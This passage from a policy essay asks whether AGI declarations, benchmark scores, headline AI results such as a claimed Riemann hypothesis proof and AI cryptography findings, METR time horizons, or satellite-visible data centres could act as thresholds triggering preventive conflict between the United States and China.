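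OpenAI (2025) announced the new terms on 28 October. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The declaration would also have less effect than before. Microsoft, which now held about 27 per cent of the company, would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including any built after AGI, until 2032. Once the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would lose its exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end in 2030 in any case.

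One provision set thresholds of computing power, which can be measured. The thresholds would apply to Microsoft's models if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI. OpenAI gave no figure but said the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Engineers at both companies could have checked compliance without agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

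The arrangements for the panel were much vaguer. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the companies had not revealed who would sit on it, what criteria it would use, or what they meant by AGI. In a joint podcast, the two chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, made clear that they defined AGI differently. Like the American and Israeli negotiators who both accepted the word "introduce", they had agreed on a term without agreeing on its meaning. They had agreed on who would settle a dispute about it, which may be enough between companies. But a Chinese official would have had little reason to accept a ruling based on undisclosed criteria from experts chosen by two American firms.

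In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. The companies gave up both in an amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI.

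Willison concluded that the clause no longer had any force, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, read the new terms the same way. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed this in September when he told reporters that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

| Terms | Who could decide that OpenAI had reached AGI | What Microsoft would then lose |
|---|---|---|
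| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI (from 2023, reportedly subject to a profit test) | Commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, with verification by a panel | Exclusivity, its share of revenue and access to research methods |
| From April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

OpenAI and Microsoft had a lot of money at stake, courts to enforce their contract and freedom to choose any definition, yet they replaced the AGI threshold with fixed dates after six months of the panel. They said they wanted greater predictability, but they also had commercial motives, since the new terms let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. Even so, their choice makes it seem less likely that two rival governments, with no court above them, could write an AGI threshold into a treaty.

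### Amazon's undisclosed milestone

Another OpenAI contract may still include an AGI condition. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at first and $35 billion later. Shortly before, The Information had reported that the second payment could depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching an AGI milestone. Reuters relayed the report but could not immediately verify it. Amazon said only that it would invest the $35 billion "when certain conditions are met".

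According to official filings reviewed by GeekWire, Amazon can buy the remaining shares at any time, but must buy them if OpenAI sells shares to the public or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs. Amazon would have five business days to pay after a Mandatory Funding Event, which the published version of the filing does not define. Amazon's commitment expires at the end of 2028.

Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire took as a sign that the hidden milestone is not AGI. But the remark rules out only deals like Microsoft's, in which an investor's rights would have ended when OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI could still have a deal in which reaching AGI releases another $35 billion. If the milestone is AGI, a sudden payment might be the first public sign that OpenAI had reached it, but it would be weak evidence because Amazon is free to pay early.

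### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Executives have talked about AGI much more freely than their lawyers have. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, preferred the term "powerful AI" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In February 2025 Nadella objected to companies awarding themselves AGI milestones; Microsoft stood to lose rights if OpenAI declared AGI. By August, according to The Decoder, Altman was calling AGI "not a super useful term". That autumn he and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that meant when the time came.

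Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI models, went further in March 2026. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI system would be able to start, grow and run a successful technology company worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) describes this as a very unusual metric for AGI. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." According to *Jensen Huang*, Keegan's report for Sherwood News, he then hedged, pointing to what Fridman had left unspecified.

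OpenAI came closest to officially announcing AGI on 3 September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. According to an account of the press briefing quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

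Journalists immediately disagreed about what Greg Brockman had said. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported for Axios that executives thought the release could mark the arrival of AGI. Constantin (2026) made the stronger claim in the title *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. An intelligence analyst in Beijing would have had to decide which account of his statement was right before assessing whether the statement was true.

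Five days later Huang declared on the social network X that "AGI has arrived", and credited Astra. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more to come. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round in February. Huang had now announced the arrival of AGI twice in six months, which suggests that he was not describing a single recognisable event.

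Many specialists were unconvinced. Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a continuing debate among AI researchers, and the Australian experts consulted for Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) disputed the claim. No authority had to rule on it before the release. According to Constantin, the American government review that Brockman cited is voluntary and is not official clearance, and the European Union has no check before release.

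Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term, which OpenAI could use without penalty. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and they carry little information when the speaker would gain from making them whether or not they were true. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel and put Microsoft's revenue at risk, but by September 2026 it would have had no such consequences. Brockman may have been right about Astra, but a foreign government could not learn much from his saying so and would have had to judge the model by what it could do.

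A company with a decisive system might also say nothing. The October 2025 terms referred to models "intended for internal deployment or research only", so the two companies already expected some models to stay inside the laboratory. A government that waited for a declaration could therefore act too late, or react to a claim made for marketing. The United States and China were still at peace three months after the announcements of September 2026, but this is weak evidence about whether a declaration can lead to war, because so few people treated the announcements as decisive.

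### A score out of 100

An outside standard would serve governments better than a company's word. The most ambitious is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Eric Schmidt and Adam Khoja, who have both also written in favour of MAIM with Dan Hendrycks.

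To measure this, they borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different mental tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt it into ten broad abilities, each tested with questions and tasks and worth 10 points. A score of 100 means AGI. They scored two of OpenAI's models.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
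|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile is very uneven. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, because it did not keep learning from one conversation to the next. Users can partly compensate by giving a model long documents each time, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard that as a workaround that hides the weakness. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. In August 2026, a month before Brockman welcomed the AGI era, their website still gave scores for only these two models.

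The total depends on choices that others could reasonably make differently. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. A system that scored 90 per cent for speed and zero for storing memories would get nine points from the two, though one might doubt that a system that cannot retain new information is generally intelligent.

If storing memories counted for 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 51. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, both models would get zero, because a zero on any ability would make the overall score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that a total can mislead, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. This is sensible for research, but eleven numbers make a poorer focal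 point than one, because each government could stress the abilities that suited its case.

Grading is another source of disagreement. The definition specifies tasks and lets anyone judge whether a system can do them, using the best tests available. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at different scores. Without a fixed test, the definition is harder for companies to game, since they can't simply train a model on the test questions. But American and Chinese officials could both follow the instructions honestly and give the same model different total scores. The examples are also in English, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that they are not culturally neutral, so China would have an obvious reason to object if Washington used them to judge a Chinese model.

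The definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues was never meant to measure danger. They list other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can design and produce a pandemic pathogen, AI that can attack a power grid, and AI that can do all of AI research by itself. A system might do any of these while scoring well below 100. Hendrycks and Khoja can therefore define AGI carefully and still consistently think it would be a poor trigger for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject the reported $100 billion test, because the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being intelligent.

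### Skill or learning?

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, so knowledge alone does not count. His ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that people find easy and that a system cannot prepare for by memorising answers. In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, the system has to work out an unfamiliar task without instructions.

*Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reports that when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people scored 100 per cent and leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored below 1 per cent. That same week, Huang said that AGI had been achieved. Newer models have since replaced the ones that failed, so the result is best read as evidence about the definitions of AGI. An investor could consider a system AGI on the same day that Chollet considered it a complete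 failure.

Hendrycks and colleagues include puzzles like Chollet's, but only as part of one of their ten abilities, reasoning about new problems. A model could fail at everything Chollet cares about and still score more than 90 out of 100. Testing would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what to test.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compared these and several other definitions by testing each on the strong claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under Chollet's definition, Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and a Google DeepMind scale that placed the leading models at its first level, "Emerging AGI". Under definitions based on replacing human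 workers, the result was unclear without better data on jobs. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and says others need to repeat the exercise.

Aguilera Briones's more useful proposal is to ask who wrote a definition, what they gain from it, who certifies that a system meets it, and who may change it. The OpenAI–Microsoft clause does badly on all four questions. Two companies with a stake in the outcome wrote it, the certifying panel had no announced members, and the companies could drop the arrangement when it suited them, as they did. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is more independent, but nobody is responsible for certifying that a system meets it. Aguilera Briones argues that countries need institutions that can contest and revise such imported categories. If countries build them, the number of AGI definitions may well grow.

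### Two Moonshots

RAND had already run an exercise in which people playing American officials responded to a company's claim of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the exercise, called Two Moonshots. Like the others in its series, it simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the group has to recommend a course of action to the president.

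Rich Girven, also of RAND, reports that the whole series included 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, each using one of nine scenarios. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. They spent more than 1,400 hours in total, which works out at 13 or 14 people a session. At that rate, about 80 people would have taken part in the six runs of Two Moonshots, if nobody played twice.

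In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI and asks for direct government support.

The players first had to judge whether a 12-month Chinese program was technically plausible and whether the American company had built what it said it had. In 1949 the Air Force could show Vannevar Bush's panel radioactive dust, but the players had only the company's account of its own product, and the company was asking for help. Girven lists credible technical verification among the needs that came up across the six runs. Predd and colleagues similarly report that participants wanted the government to build the capacity to understand AI development at home as well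 as abroad.

Even a verified claim would have left the players divided, because they defined AGI differently. According to Predd and colleagues, the players' definitions affected how much time they thought the government had, and their recommendations depended on that judgement. Players who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to reach it favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that would help American developers but might make a crisis with China less stable.

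Players who worried most about falling behind recommended speeding up American progress or countering China's, while those who worried most about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Players agreed more on practical help for AI companies. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Predd and colleagues do not mention a military strike in their key takeaways.

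This is modest evidence against the first premise of the threshold argument, that leaders need a recognisable occasion before they can choose war. The scenario gave the players such an occasion, a dated claim they had all heard, and they still disagreed about what to do. Their expectations of what AGI would bring seem to have mattered more, which fits Burdette and Demelash's account of preventive war. But the players knew nobody would die, and two hours is too short to show how a real cabinet would behave after weeks of argument.

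The exercise cannot show what Beijing would do, since no participant represented it. The designers decided in advance that China would launch its program, and the players discussed only the American response. In the second turn, an American company claims to have AGI, so China is the country with a motive for preventive war. The players debated how to use a possible lead, but the decision that matters most for the risk of war would have been Beijing's.

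Chinese leaders might dismiss the company's claim as marketing, or believe it sooner than the Americans did. Unlike the National Security Council, they could not summon the company's engineers to explain the result. Adding a Chinese team to the exercise would help only a little, because its American players would act on their own ideas of how Beijing thinks.

China could also have observed several of the measures the players recommended. A company's announcement is easy to make, but emergency funding, relaxed energy rules and access to secret data would show that the American government took the claim seriously. If Beijing were looking for proof that a rival had AGI, these measures might persuade it more than the company's announcement.

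## Headline AI results, from AlphaGo to the discoveries of 2026

Striking public results, such as a win at Go or the proof of a theorem, are better candidates for focal points than company statements. Everybody hears of them at about the same time, and outsiders can usually check them, whereas a company can declare AGI whenever it likes. Governments have acted after several such results since 2016, mostly by spending money, restricting trade or tightening security.

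### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. Many specialists had thought this was a decade away. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, by three games to none in Wuzhen, China. That July the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

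There is good evidence that AlphaGo influenced the plan. The New York Times reported in July 2017 that two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI called the match against Lee Sedol a sort of "Sputnik moment". The investor Kai-Fu Lee popularised the comparison in *AI Superpowers* (2018) and wrote that more than 280 million Chinese people had watched the games. Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that its strategists took the result as a sign that AI might rival people at the kind of planning war requires.

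But Chinese officials had begun planning for AI before AlphaGo's match in Seoul. The State Council made AI one of eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, eight months before the match. The Chinese Academy of Engineering began a study of "AI 2.0" the same year. The Obama administration's AI research strategy, published in October 2016, may also have spurred Beijing. AlphaGo probably made the plan more ambitious and brought it forward.

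South Korea's response is easier to link to AlphaGo, because its government announced about a trillion won for AI research two days after Lee's last game. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. Neither government threatened anyone over the company's lead.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the "wake-up call"

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion in a day, because investors feared that good AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. That evening President Trump said that the release should be "a wake-up call for our industries" and that cheaper AI would be a good thing.

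R1 surprised many American officials, who had expected export controls on advanced chips to hold China further back. Yet DeepSeek had published the most startling figure a month earlier, in December 2024, when it put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, at less than $6 million. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling costs. Similarly, AlphaGo's developers reported in January 2016 that it had beaten the European champion, but governments reacted only after the televised match in March. In both cases governments responded to the publicity, after the evidence was already available.

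Australia, Texas and the US Navy, among others, barred DeepSeek's software from official devices, mainly because they feared that Chinese authorities could obtain users' data. In April 2025 Washington restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. DeepSeek was only one of several reasons for the restriction, which Washington reversed within months. Trump signed his order to remove barriers to American AI development on 23 January, four days before the market fell, although the order is sometimes listed among the consequences.

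### A proof named in advance

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had found the proof valid.

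The proof is better evidence than the radioactive dust of 1949, because Chinese mathematicians can run the same check as American ones and neither side has to trust Anthropic. Schelling would also have valued the fact that people had singled out this result beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, as saying that for three decades people had named it as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. The uranium would not yet be usable in a bomb, but the same process might soon enrich it further.

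The comparison is apt in one respect, since enriching uranium to 15 per cent takes about 88 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, by the formula used earlier for Iran. But no such formula exists for AI, so nobody can calculate how much work separates a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from a system that could threaten a state. Yudkowsky is alarmed because he thinks the methods should extend to anything a computer can test, including improvements to AI itself.

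Some evidence suggests that the remaining distance is considerable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. AI research also involves choosing what to investigate, which a proof checker cannot grade.

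The proof drew much commentary. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, likened it to Move 37, AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee. But no government is publicly known to have made a threat or taken emergency measures because of it. The people who had named the result in advance were writers on AI, not government ministers, so it was a threshold but not a red line, because no state had attached a penalty to it. The proof also didn't give anyone a weapon. Cryptographers had long been willing to assume that the hypothesis was true, so proving it did not show them how to break a code.

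### The cryptography warnings

That autumn, governments reacted to AI results in mathematics that they had learned of in private. Most encryption on the internet relies on problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, such as recovering two large prime numbers from their product. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so governments had already begun moving to "post-quantum" methods based on different mathematics.

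AI had been making progress against such methods for months. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a post-quantum method for signing digital documents, and a new attack on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical.

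Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged the operators of sensitive government systems to switch to post-quantum encryption faster. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the agency's guidance did not change the standards that were under theoretical attack. The agency was worried about something else that AI companies had disclosed confidentially. Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies supported the call.

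On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the agency made the request weeks before the public warnings and wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gives a similar account for Axios. The companies had told officials that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company paused. The NSA disputed the reports, as Barrett (2026) described on 8 December in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

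Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and would not publish their methods. They did not announce a pause and instead cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

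### A specific danger or the idea of AGI?

The American documents are full of references to superintelligence. The agencies wrote of "frontier SI companies", and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) explains that SI stands for Super Intelligence. This was probably only a change of vocabulary, not an announcement that a threshold had been crossed. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump had been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence" and had used the term in naming a task force in October. An analyst in Beijing who found the term in an NSA notice could not take it as evidence that anyone had built a superintelligence.

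The officials' actions fit a specific danger much better. They wanted to replace particular kinds of encryption, and reportedly wanted research on the same subject paused. They had behaved similarly in June, when NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* described a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies told company boards to check that their defences would hold in a real incident. The one sign of a broader concern in VandeHei's report is that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, but the reasons are unclear.

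This distinction matters for the risk of war because a specific danger often has a specific remedy. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing their encryption in the first half of 2027. A government that fears for its secrets can do the same, and would lose far less by doing so than by attacking the country that might read them. It would have no such obvious defence against AGI in general.

The episode also suggests that the results with the most military value will seldom make good focal points. A state that can break its rival's codes gains most if the rival does not know, because a rival that knows will change them. American officials had to warn their own side without revealing too much, and they confused nearly everyone. The NSA wrote of "a significant threat" on the same day that it and two other agencies denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Matthew Prince, the head of the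 internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed. He advised people to assume that the problem covered RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most common public-key systems, in a message reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The companies named no system. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cryptocurrencies plunging while shares in cybersecurity firms soared. A foreign government could learn from this that the Americans had found something, but not how much it shifted the balance of power.

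### A steep curve without a step

Headline results look like sudden jumps because a proof is either complete or not, but the ability that produces them can grow smoothly. If AI systems get steadily better at mathematics, they will solve famous problems one after another, each at a time that depends on its difficulty.

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure the underlying growth. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve showing how each AI model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI takes. Even a single model has no sharp limit on the length of task it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example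 of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, and METR found that steady doubling fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a curve that shoots up to infinity at some date. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours. If that pace continued, the horizon m months later would be

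h = 27 × 2^(m/3.6) hours.

Suppose a government wanted to draw a red line on this curve and chose a round number.

| Red line | Task length | Date the trend reaches it | Horizon a year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working week | 40 hours | January 2027 | 400 hours |
| A working month | 167 hours | September 2027 | 1,700 hours |
| A working year | 2,000 hours | October 2028 | 20,000 hours |

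Nothing special happens at any of these points. The best model would go from 10 per cent below a line to 10 per cent above it in about a month, and a year later its horizon would be ten times that line. Diplomacy is much slower. Negotiators took almost twenty months to turn the interim nuclear deal with Iran into the agreement of July 2015. In twenty months at this pace, the horizon would grow 47-fold, from 27 hours to about 1,270 hours.

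Rivals also could not easily agree on when a model had crossed a line. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, discusses a model released in February with a time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model might have been well short of a 40-hour line or well over it. At the current pace, that range covers 13 months of progress. METR has since added harder tasks, which should help, but the choice of tasks also matters. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A government that preferred the companies' figures would expect models to cross any given line about a year and a half later.

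A threshold for the speed of progress works little better. Anthropic's safety policy includes one for AI doubling the pace of its own improvement. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that the company told prospective shareholders in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thought it already had. Outsiders cannot settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that researchers on both sides were still very uncertain how to interpret it.

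These results support Mazarr's view that AI progress comes in many small steps, but not his expectation that it will be slow. A tenfold gain each year is gradual only in that it has no jumps. If military power followed a similar curve, a state could fall far behind within one budget cycle, which is the case Powell considers dangerous.

### Seizing on one vivid result

A leader can believe that AI progress has jumped when it has not, because a result, like Schelling's information booth, can stand out without being important. Sputnik did little except transmit a radio signal, but within a year of its launch the United States had created NASA and passed a large program of aid for science education.

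Beliefs can also jump without a jump in capabilities. Yudkowsky noted that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters had expected one in 2035. A proof that arrives nine years early could change overnight how soon leaders expect power to shift. In a milder example, Cotra guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this was much too low, but November's figure of 27 hours, on a revised set of tasks, was close to her January guess. A government that had made policy in March might have overreacted.

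In the results that moved governments most, a foreign competitor had won or drawn level, a large audience had seen it, and officials already had plans that the news could help them pass. China was working on an AI strategy before AlphaGo won, and some American politicians wanted tighter chip controls before R1. The Riemann proof had a large audience but no obvious loser, since Alpöge worked for an American company and mathematicians everywhere could use the result.

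So far, officials waiting for an occasion to act have planned to fund research or restrict trade. In 1964, Rostow and Bundy were looking for an event that would justify bombing China's nuclear plants. If a government today had adopted MAIM and prepared its sabotage in advance, officials who wanted to go ahead could use the next famous AI result to justify it, even if the result was weak evidence of how close the rival was to a decisive system.

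## Large computing clusters as visible thresholds

A data centre big enough to train a leading AI model takes a year or two to build, and satellites can photograph it the whole time. Training requires tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips working together, along with buildings, cooling and as much electricity as a city uses. If AGI development has a physical counterpart to Iran's enrichment plants, it is these clusters. A rival can see where the work might happen and roughly how much computing it could involve, but not how far the work has progressed.

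### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of 99 AI data centres. The five with the most power for computing are all American. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts (MW), about enough to power San Diego. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW.

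Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts find sites through news and company announcements, study satellite pictures and permits, and then estimate each site's power, number of chips and cost. The cooling equipment outside a building is a good clue to its power, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that has to be removed.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much detail satellite images can reveal about a site in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing land in October 2023. One of the three zones lacks the cooling that AI chips would need, so the analysts don't count it. Vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked in front, and coloured streaks on the fans led them to judge that other buildings had started operating. (Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade leaves a coloured blur.) A local government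 notice helped them estimate when the next building would open.

It is much harder to tell from pictures what is inside a site. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a Chinese site with 169 MW of power, about the same as Horinger's 170 MW, but Epoch thinks it has only two-fifths of Horinger's computing capacity because its chips are weaker. Epoch's analysts can't see the chips, so they infer which ones a site uses from sales and company statements. They are also unsure who uses some sites. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221 MW site whose chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

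Satellite images don't show which model a company is training, how it is training it, or whether the result is any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore treats them as one of several tools for checking a future agreement. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026. A government with its own satellites and spies could presumably find more of it.

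### From megawatts to 10^25 operations

Several laws set thresholds for computing power. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, each one addition or multiplication. Horinger's figures show how long a site would need to perform that many operations.

1. Epoch puts the power available for computing at 170 MW.
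2. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. With the Huawei chips it thinks are installed, each megawatt supports about 480 of these, which makes about 81,000.
3. One H100-equivalent can do at most about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, using 8-bit numbers. The whole site can therefore do 1.6 × 10^20.
4. Training never reaches the maximum, because chips wait for data and for one another. If the site manages 30 per cent, which is an assumption, the time needed is

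10^25 / (0.3 × 1.6 × 10^20) = 208,000 seconds, or 2.4 days.

The same calculation for other sites gives the following times. The last row uses the projection for early 2028 in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which describes a site under construction in Abu Dhabi.

| Site | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | Peak operations a second | Time to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 2.9 × 10^21 | 3 hours |
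| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 2.0 × 10^21 | 5 hours |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 6 hours |
| Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 38 hours |
| Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 58 hours |
| Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 | 6.3 × 10^19 | 6 days |
| Stargate UAE (planned) | 1,000 MW | 2,021,000 | 4.0 × 10^21 | 2 hours |

These times assume that a site is used for nothing else, and they would roughly double if the company trained with more precise 16-bit numbers. Even so, Colossus 2 could pass the European line in an afternoon, although very few models had passed it when legislators agreed on it in late 2023. A foreign analyst who sees Colossus 2 can tell that its owner could cross the line at any time, but not whether it has.

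The European law does not depend on satellites because companies must notify the European Commission when a model reaches the computing threshold. The law treats that threshold only as a first filter. A company can argue that its model lacks the capabilities that would make it risky, and the Commission can designate models that used less computing. A rival government would get no such notice and would have no one to hear its arguments.

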